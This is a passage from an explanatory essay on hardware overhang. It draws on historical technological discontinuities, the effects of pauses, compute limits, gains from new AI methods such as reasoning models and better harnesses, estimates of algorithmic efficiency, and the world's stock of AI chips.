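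Of the ten cases, superconductors are perhaps the closest to a jump that came from finding a missing insight. Physicists had been finding materials that superconduct at slightly higher temperatures since 1911, and they thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found an unexpected ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. A related material reached more than 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. The rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

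Many other jumps also started a period of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress soon afterwards.

### Applying the base rate to AI

On average, each trend had one large robust jump per 1,000 years. Taken at face value, this gives any one trend about a 2% chance of such a jump in twenty years. AI Impacts also pools the years of all the trends, which gives a lower rate of about one jump per 5,000 years, but that rate depends heavily on how many ancient centuries with poor data one includes. Large robust jumps look more important as a share of progress, since they account for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

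A more serious problem in applying the study to AI is that it measures jumps in years of previous progress. If algorithmic efficiency is improving threefold a year, a ten-year jump means a gain of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000-fold. A sudden hundredfold gain would equal only 4.2 years of progress, too little to count among the 88 jumps. The study is therefore evidence against enormous leaps in efficiency, but it gives little guidance on the chance of a tenfold or hundredfold one, which could matter a great deal.

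The type of measure also matters. The 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are plenty of small ones to find.

By that reasoning, scores on popular AI tests should rise fairly smoothly, because companies spend so much on raising them. Neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, jumped by ten years' worth of progress, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results for image recognition. Far less money goes into improving the best AI that could run on a single gaming card than into raising popular test scores, and that AI's performance is what would jump first if Byrnes is right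 about brain-like AI.

### Nuclear weapons on two measures

People often cite the atomic bomb as the clearest case of a technological jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the jump by relative effectiveness, or how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the explosive. Chemical explosives had gone from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The jump is equal to an estimated 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if that progress is treated as exponential, and over 3,000 years if it is treated as linear.

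The cost of a given amount of explosive power did not clearly improve. The figures below are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, with the cost of the whole project shared among the nine built by 1946 | $111,000 |
| 3,000 weapons that the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

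These estimates are weak. The estimated cost of making one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the material, while the nuclear figures cover a whole weapon, so conventional bombs probably cost more than the table suggests. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices, so it could not have measured any jump in cost-effectiveness. The 2013 figure is also very approximate, since some of those weapons may be refurbished old ones, but it suggests that nuclear explosives eventually became far cheaper.

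A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people chose explosive power per dollar in order to make the jump disappear. What mattered about the bomb, in the commenter's view, was that physics allowed it at all, with an energy density about a million times that of chemical explosives. (The factor of 4,500 is lower partly because it counts the weight of the entire bomb.)

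The commenter has a point, because an air force that can destroy a city with one plane is in a new position, even if ordinary bombs could have done the same damage at no greater cost. But cost limits how widely a new capability can spread at first. If the first system to use a new AI method were extremely capable but extremely expensive to run, its owners would have a new capability but couldn't use it for much ordinary work.

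The history of the atomic bomb also weakens the idea that buyers will smooth out a jump by paying for early versions. A few years before the first bombs, physicists generally did not think them possible, so nobody had weighed the investment and rejected it. According to AI Impacts, once people took the possibility seriously, they thought it worth a significant fraction of national income. Similarly, a company can't invest gradually in an AI method that none of its researchers thinks will work.

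Yudkowsky compared an AI that gains access to more hardware to a pile of uranium approaching a chain reaction. AI Impacts doubts that the chain reaction explains why the atomic bomb was such a large jump, and attributes the jump to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The equivalent question for AI is how far today's methods are from the best possible ones, and we could not answer it just by showing that a threshold exists.

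### How much depends on the trend line

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace's team had no full record of the world's largest ships, so they compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. If ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and in this case would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. By that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

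AI forecasters face the same choice of curve. Those whose models have AI progress accelerating towards infinity might see a sudden leap as roughly on schedule, while someone extending an exponential would call it a historic break. Ship size did not follow the hyperbola for long, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years, until its owners sold it and it was used to lay telegraph cables.

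Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent check on the same ship, shows a clear jump in length. Sempere found that the *Great Eastern* was the first ship in Europe to surpass the 115-metre length of an Egyptian ship from about 200 BC, although poorly documented Chinese or Javanese ships may have done so earlier.

Past records can be as uncertain as the curve. Grace gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about one mile, set by another German gun, but AI Impacts' table of altitudes includes a balloon that reached 7,280 metres, or 4.5 miles, in 1803. The Paris Gun fired shells to about 25 miles, far above either figure. If the jump had been smaller, an omission like that could have changed the result.

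AI Impacts gives two different dates and sizes for what is almost certainly the same jump in chess ratings. It illustrates its definition of a discontinuity with a jump in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress at the previous rate. *Historic trends in chess AI*, also by AI Impacts, describes a jump of four years in 2008 and finds none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Both use ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware, and progress on that list was otherwise very regular. The data give the leading program at the end of each year, and the dates may differ because one refers to the last point before the jump and the other to the first point after it.

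Hippke, whose experiments measured the overhang in chess, also dates the jump to 2008 and links it to a program called Rybka. In a comment under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he says he thinks the jump is an artefact of the Swedish list and that similar lists don't have it.

The records contradict him on the second point. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that the Swedish association moved some programs to a much faster computer in 2008, which raised the average rating by about 120 points. Deep Rybka 3 took the lead at the same time. But two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped around that time.

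The leading programs on the Swedish list had been gaining about 50 points a year, so the new computer accounts for roughly 2.4 years' worth of progress. That leaves about two years' worth for the better program, or slightly more if the whole jump equalled more than five years of progress. One of the other lists sets thinking times to match a single type of computer, so its 2008 jump is a small but real case of a new method suddenly getting more out of existing hardware. The same list had another jump in 2006, also from a new version of Rybka, while twelve other changes of leading program made much less difference.

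### Heninger's search for catch-up after a pause

An overhang could also build up if governments or companies stopped AI development while chips kept improving. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for precedents. He imagined a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that then ends completely. In this scenario, developers could immediately train on much better hardware once the ban ended, and capabilities would rise very quickly until they were back on their old trend.

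He searched the 21 case studies from the discontinuity project and the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them recording the cost and production of a technology over time. He looked through several hundred graphs for steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the earlier trend. The pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, because we can learn little about a ban from a pause that happens when engineers run out of ideas. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

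Heninger found no good examples of overhang in other technologies. The closest was the land speed record, which made no significant progress between 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and 1963. During that time, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years. They did not quite return to the 1920–1940 trend before another pause began. Heninger notes that few people spent much money on the record, and that someone might have built a jet car earlier if it had mattered more.

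Heninger considered alcohol in the United States because manufacturing improved greatly during Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, but could not find comparable production costs from before and after. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Optical cables came closest to the pattern Heninger was looking for, but the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change. Moving from the third to the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and then brought faster growth. Heninger sets this case aside because it is not about policy, but it is directly relevant to a hardware overhang caused by missing methods. It fits Sandberg's view that a longer wait leads to a sharper rise. The rise was still modest by historical standards, as AI Impacts found no jump in optical fibre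 capacity worth more than ten years of progress.

Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Bans seldom end completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA. Strict guidelines replaced the ban, and although they have since loosened, the rules are still tighter than before the ban. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled staff, and the staff may take years to replace. A ban on AI could also slow progress in hardware, because chipmakers would lose one of their main markets. Makers of jet engines lost no such market when nobody was building record-breaking cars.

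He concludes that AI progress would more probably resume at its old rate or a slower one, though he still considers an overhang plausible. His survey is weakened by the fact that most of its technologies were limited by research and design. When people stop doing research, nothing accumulates that would let them catch up later. AI developers also depend on computing power, which other people's work makes cheaper, and they can use more of it to train larger, more capable models. The land speed record is the one case he found in which an important input clearly kept improving during a pause with an outside cause, and progress did speed up afterwards. One example cannot establish a rule, but it makes the several hundred other graphs weaker evidence against an overhang in AI than they seem.

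### Conditions for catch-up in AI

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, also written for AI Impacts, considers a policy that limits training compute. He argues that such a limit would lead to rapid progress later only if it ended suddenly or developers found a way around it, and only if progress could catch up with where it would otherwise have been.

A limit could end suddenly if it expired, if a court struck it down, or if a government repealed it for fear of a foreign rival. Policymakers can make this less likely by raising the limit in steps or by replacing it with safety checks on training runs. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, would not leave hardware unused in the same way.

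Whether progress could catch up after a pause depends on how much developers learn from earlier training runs. In one simple model, they return to an underlying curve as soon as the pause ends, as if they had never stopped. In the other, they resume at their old pace and stay behind by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman expects an outcome between the two. It may help to ask how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. A company would also probably do better at a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it had done one a tenth as large the year before.

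A pause would interrupt other sources of progress too. AI products bring in revenue that pays for larger models, successful laboratories attract researchers, and AI tools speed up research. Stein-Perlman thinks full catch-up is less realistic without these. He also doubts that a limit on compute would make companies improve their methods much faster, since he expects them to be working on methods as hard as they can already. Some methods become useful only at larger scales, so developers might not find them while the limit was in force.

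The amount of hardware that accumulates during a pause depends on how long the pause lasts and whether chipmakers keep expanding. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at the estimated 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times as large after five years. If chipmakers lost customers and growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, it would be less than eight times as large.

Short pauses by individual companies are a poor test of any of this. Capacity growing 3.3-fold a year rises by only about 10% in a month. That much extra training compute would add well under one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by the estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even a full catch-up would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between one model and the next. Rivals would also have kept working, and a company that stopped only some kinds of training could have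 continued its research on methods.

### Whether moving early avoids an overhang

Sam Altman argued for building AI quickly so that the best systems would leave little hardware idle. Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* is that nobody is close to knowing how to reliably align AI systems, or make them pursue what their designers intend, and that building powerful systems sooner does not solve this problem.

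They also doubt that a rapid series of ever smarter systems would teach people the engineering discipline they need. Stein-Perlman sees more value in gradual progress, because it gives society time to prepare and researchers time to study powerful models before the most dangerous ones arrive. He still thinks it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI would be bad for safety because of an overhang. A long pause followed by a sudden rise would be more useful if safety researchers can make progress without the latest models. If they depend heavily on those models, much of the extra time would be wasted.

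Altman's later spending on hardware points to a flaw in his argument, although acting against his own argument does not by itself refute it. The argument treats the supply of hardware as fixed, so using more now leaves less for a later discovery. In practice, successful AI products bring in money that companies spend on more chips. Moving early can therefore increase the hardware available when someone finds a much better method.

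## When new methods raised what AI hardware could do

Researchers have several times got much more out of AI hardware that was already on sale or in use. The best-measured cases showed gains of roughly tenfold within about a year. No case so far resembles the scenario in which a single insight lets a huge stock of idle computers run AI far more capable than any before it, although the usual measurements could miss part of such an event.

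### Gaming chips and AlexNet

People had most of the ideas behind modern neural networks decades before they could make good use of them. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963. This procedure works out how to adjust a network's internal numbers. Others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and by 1989 researchers were using it to train convolutional networks, a design suited to images.

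Ordinary processors were a poor match for these ideas because they are good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another, while a neural network needs a vast number of simple multiplications that can run side by side. Engineers built some special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but the chips had no consumer market to fund further development.

Graphics chips (GPUs), sold mainly for video games, do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. One GPU does far more arithmetic than one core, so this comparison mostly shows how much better GPUs suited the method.

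For most of this history, methods existed before the hardware they needed, the reverse of a hardware overhang. An overhang existed only in the last few years of it, when fast gaming chips were on sale but few researchers knew how to train large networks on them. The earliest attempts Hooker cites date from 2004, about eight years before a result that changed the field.

AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, getting 16.4% of the images wrong. The best program in the first contest, in 2010, had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. Every entry in 2011 still got at least a quarter of the images wrong.

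The size of the jump depends on what trend you assume came before it. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates it at three years of progress if the error rate had been falling linearly, four if the logarithm of the error rate had been falling linearly, and six if its reciprocal had been rising linearly. The last two trends are more plausible, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But the contest had run only twice before, which is too few data points to establish the shape of the trend.

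Further gains came in smaller steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. The largest step came from GoogLeNet in 2014, which needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and no later design improved on its predecessor by more than about 2.6 times. The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small choices. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, they would have lost almost no accuracy, but the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

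A larger single gain came in machine translation, where the transformer, introduced in 2017, needed about nine times less compute to match a Google system from a year earlier, and 61 times less to match a system from three years earlier. The ninefold figure is probably a better guide to what developers could gain at once than the 352-fold advantage Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

### GPT-3 and Jones's forecast

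In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 but similar in design. OpenAI had mainly found that scaling up a known method worked very well.

Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) argued that many companies could now do the same on a much larger scale. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

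He based his case on budgets. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development, and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. A company of that size could easily spend $1 billion on a larger model if its executives expected to profit from it. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, a self-driving car company that was much further from having a product it could sell widely.

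Jones thought compute might also become much cheaper. Based on GPT-3's estimated price, a petaFLOPS-day (about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) cost around $1,000, while the cheapest gaming cards could in theory supply the same compute for $25. He treated $25 as a limit that nobody would reach in practice, since GPT-3 would otherwise have appeared sooner.

He also considered other possible obstacles. A model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, but he estimated that the world's books alone contained more than that. Running such a model would cost about $2 per page of output, which was still cheap compared with paying a person. He was less sure that half a million chips could be linked together, or that larger models would keep improving at the same rate.

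Chip supply was a more serious problem. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had used about 1% of the data-centre chips that Nvidia sold in a quarter. A project a hundred times larger would have needed a whole quarter's sales, so several companies could not have started one at the same time. What Jones called an overhang was mostly unspent money, since the chips were largely in use elsewhere or had not yet left the factory.

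Nine months later, no company had announced anything close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones now considered his post rather shrill and wished he had made more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase in that time very unlikely. He had treated his own strong reaction to GPT-3 as typical, when it was unusual even among people who worried about AI. He still believed AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled them was much harder than he had thought.

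GPT-4 followed in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. It used roughly 40 times as much training compute as GPT-3, based on Jones's figures for the earlier model. His calculations of what companies could afford were reasonable, but he was wrong about how fast they would act.

One commenter under the post had offered an explanation at the time. Google's AI researchers had the money and had invented the transformer, but most did not believe that scaling a simple design would lead to general intelligence. DeepMind, which Google owns, expected to recreate the brain's abilities one module at a time. The commenter also recalled that the roboticist Moravec had assumed nobody would give AI researchers supercomputers until their methods had worked on machines a graduate student could afford, which AlexNet seemed to confirm.

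Doubt of this kind can keep an overhang in place for years. It also slows the eventual capability gains, because organisations have to be convinced one at a time. It would probably cause less delay today, because companies that have already filled data centres with AI chips and seen scaling work need much less persuading to try a promising method.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. It had trained a language model to work through a problem in writing before answering. During this training, the model attempts many problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the habits that lead to correct answers. Afterwards, the model can make good use of much more inference compute on a hard question.

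OpenAI was already using the chips needed for reasoning models to serve ordinary models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the extra training most likely added less than 20% to the compute already used to train the underlying model.

To measure the gain, Epoch AI estimated how much more compute OpenAI would have needed to match o1's score on a test through ordinary training. They fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's models to their scores on the test. They found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute used for GPT-4o, the model on which o1 was probably based. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, the ratio was about nine.

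Other tests and pairs of models gave results between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. That may be a larger gain than the transformer brought, at least on these tests. The estimate is rough, partly because companies don't reveal which models they build on. Epoch AI had to assume, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training.

About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, seems to come from the training itself and half from letting the model think for longer, so a tenfold gain would be roughly a threefold gain from each, multiplied together. Developers keep the gain from training even when the model answers at once, but they pay for longer thinking on every question.

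Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor in Epoch AI's tests, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens. If each token takes the same amount of compute, chips that could handle 60 conversations with the old model can handle only one to three with the new one using extended thinking.

In the example of the million chips, a better method let the world run many more copies of the same quality. Reasoning models instead use a fixed stock of hardware to give better answers from fewer copies. A company with plenty of spare inference compute benefits most, while one whose chips are all busy has to turn customers away, charge more or limit how much reasoning goes into each answer.

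The gain was also uneven. Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on about 90% of the tests that Epoch AI compared, usually by more than 5 percentage points. The improvement was large in competition mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and give the model feedback, but small in creative writing and in guessing where someone took a photograph.

### What caused the acceleration of 2024

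Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares how fast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after these models arrived. It fits two connected straight lines to the record scores between December 2021 and December 2025. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI describes this as an acceleration of about 90%, with a plausible range from 30% to 210%.

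The timing makes it hard to credit reasoning models with the change. The best estimate of its date is 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, and the 90% range ends in August, also before that release.

The method partly explains why the change date falls in spring. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so their model can't represent a sudden jump. If the record jumped by only three points when o1-preview appeared in September and then rose at the faster rate, a line through the later scores, extended backwards, would cross the old line in about April.

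The individual scores suggest that reasoning training was important but that the faster progress did not begin with it. In May 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no reasoning training, scored 132.3, four points above the version of GPT-4o released earlier that month. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 135.2, almost exactly the 134.9 that the record would have reached by then at the old rate. The full o1, released three months later, scored 142.3, about five points above the old trend's 137.0. That gap equals seven or eight months of earlier progress, but each score is uncertain by a few points, so even this jump could be mostly noise.

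o1 scored 12.5 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o from the previous month. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that gaining that many points would take about seven times as much training compute, close to the ninefold figure from the science test. The method was equivalent to nearly ten times the training compute, but it moved the world record ahead by less than a year because GPT-4o was not the best model available and the record was already rising quickly.

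GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model without reasoning training, provides an estimate of where the record would have been without reasoning models. It scored 137.2 in February 2025, while the old trend, continued from Gemini 1.5 Pro, would have put the record at 138.7. Ordinary models therefore kept improving at about the old rate or a little slower, and reasoning models account for most of the difference. This estimate probably overstates the effect of reasoning models, because developers were moving staff and money to them from ordinary models, which might otherwise have done better.

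Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, a few other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it isn't clear that the change was sudden rather than gradual.

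The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have probably not trained them for such conditions. A year of results from before reasoning models may also be too short to reveal a change. The three measures that did show acceleration are weighted towards mathematics and programming, where reasoning training works best.

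Developers made several changes at the same time: they began to use more reinforcement learning, used more inference compute on each answer and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI can't separate their effects. Some of the acceleration must have come from the extra compute per question, and a company with a fixed number of chips can't repeat that gain indefinitely.

The method spread quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and R1 scored higher. A laboratory that discovers such a method may therefore have only a few months before its competitors' chips benefit too.

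### One model with two scores

Changes to the software around a finished model can take effect even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two "harnesses". A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier record it can see.

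Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Both results came from the same model without retraining, so the difference measures how much more a better harness can get from the model's existing abilities. This supports the idea of an elicitation overhang. Someone using the standard harness could have wrongly concluded that Astra was unable to solve many of these puzzles.

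The result is limited evidence of a jump. It compares two harnesses and does not track progress over time, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The percentages also don't show whether one harness led the model to use more inference compute. Scores on this test were already rising quickly. The best score was 0.5% when the test was released in March, and the record had been rising by about 11 points a month. At that rate, the 37-point gap between the harnesses equals three or four months of progress.

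### How fast methods improve each year

Methods also improve continuously between such events, and researchers have tried to estimate the yearly rate. The threefold figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, and an analysis of the cost of using open models gave about threefold.

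Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the rate at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and asked how quickly later developers could match an earlier model with less compute. For each level of capability, the analysis follows the model that reached it with the least training compute so far. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-measured or more relevant levels was about 60-fold. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.)

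| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The same hundredfold discovery could therefore be a jump of about four years or of barely one, depending on the estimate.

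Some of the disagreement comes from poor data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the rate that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. To estimate it, researchers need a model's release date, its training compute and its performance on a test that has stayed in use for years, and companies often keep the compute secret. When there are only a few models at each level of performance, fitting a line to the data can produce absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

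More elaborate statistical models need doubtful assumptions. One model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. The Epoch AI article, whose author co-wrote the paper in question, calls this a potentially devastating objection. Its best guess is still tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold.

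GPT-3, released in 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how much extra compute older models needed for a similar improvement, efficiency rose by a factor of two to five each year.

The estimates also differ in whether they include post-training, which covers reasoning training. The threefold figure largely leaves it out, while MIRI includes it. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong listed reasoning training among the reasons to think its estimate was too high. The reply was that reasoning training is an example of better methods. Both have a point, because a reasoning model may need less training compute but usually needs more inference compute, and the estimate counts only the saving in training compute.

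The same commenter thought that newer models are more likely to have been tuned for popular tests or trained on the test questions. Either would make old capabilities seem cheaper than they are.

Catching up is also easier than going first, because a developer can train a new model on the output of a stronger one. In an early demonstration of this technique, called distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute. This was possible only because BERT already existed. A high rate of catch-up therefore means that a new capability could spread quickly to people with little hardware, but not that anyone will soon produce a capability that no model has yet.

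Better data may be responsible for most of the improvement. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages. Now they select and process the text carefully, add text written by other models, and buy material from specialists. Surge AI, one such supplier, reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue. Better data can make the same chips far more productive, but it takes money and time to produce, so these gains are unlikely to arrive suddenly. The remaining improvement comes partly from methods whose benefit grows with scale, such as the transformer.

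### Capabilities that no earlier model had

All these rates start from a capability that some model has already reached, and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls afterwards. The 44-fold gain for image recognition, for example, starts with AlexNet. The programs of 2011 may have needed far more than 44 times AlexNet's compute to match it, but the figure leaves out that difference.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who made that estimate at OpenAI, thought this missing part was probably the larger one. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives the example of DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play simple video games. Matching AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, just by making DQN larger could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. Nobody tried this, so the saving in compute does not appear in any data.

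In the extreme case, a programmer could solve many problems by testing every possible answer, and a better method might save an astronomical amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown admit that measuring savings this way would mean little. They conclude that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards.

This is a serious gap in the evidence about hardware overhang, because a jump would be the first appearance of a capability. The yearly rates can't rule out a thousandfold improvement in something that AI cannot yet do at any affordable price. But a large improvement before a capability appears need not be sudden. Three years passed between DQN and AlphaGo, so even a thousandfold gain over that period would average tenfold a year, which is within the range of estimates for ordinary progress today.

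### The compute it takes to find a method

If finding a powerful method takes huge experiments, the laboratory that finds it will probably already be using most of its chips. But if small experiments are enough, someone could find the method on a few machines and then apply it to far more hardware.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

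Many of the experiments were small. The original transformer paper used one machine with eight GPUs and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, could do that much calculation in under an hour and a half at full speed. Training GPT-4, which is based on the transformer, took about half a million times as much compute.

About half of the innovations needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that government limits on compute would do little to slow AI research unless they were extremely tight.

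A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute to develop. Some of these produced the same mathematical result more efficiently, so researchers could check that they worked without training a whole model. Developing such innovations could still require a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips, took negligible compute to develop but required a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

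Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about a thousand H100s. That is more than most university researchers can get, but far less than leading companies use to train their models.

These figures probably understate the compute needed to discover new methods. Papers describe the experiments that worked, and Barnett could not count the earlier failures. He also left out later tests of whether an idea still works in larger models, which may take much more compute than the original experiments. He covered only pre-training in open models, so his figures exclude reasoning training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

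Researchers use large computers partly because they have them. With less hardware, they might have run smaller experiments, abandoned bad ideas sooner and looked for methods that need little computing to test. The transformer shows that a few machines can be enough to develop a method that later makes data centres far more useful.

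## How much hardware could be turned to a new method today

A method that works on a few machines matters more if its owners can quickly move it to many. Some of the world's AI chips are idle, but far more are in use for work that a better method could do on fewer chips, or that owners would drop for something more valuable. Many chips in use also do much less calculation than they could. In 2026, demand was high enough to keep even old chips in use, so most of any overhang was in machines already running.

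### The world's stock of AI chips

In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI warns that these conversions are approximate because chips also differ in memory and software.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock had tripled during the year. Epoch AI thought it would probably grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring it to 40–60 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the stock will grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by the end of 2027, which implies about 44 million at the end of 2026.

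An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 million of them would take less than an hour to do as much computation as GPT-4's training required. Nobody could link that many chips for one training run, but the comparison shows how far the stock of chips now exceeds what the models of 2023 needed.

Epoch AI's count covers AI chips in data centres and leaves out graphics cards in home computers. The newsletter article *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) notes that manufacturers were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT came out, mostly for games. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card could run a human-level AI, many of those cards belong in the count too, but they are nearly irrelevant to a method that needs thousands of closely linked chips.

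### Chips waiting for power or customers

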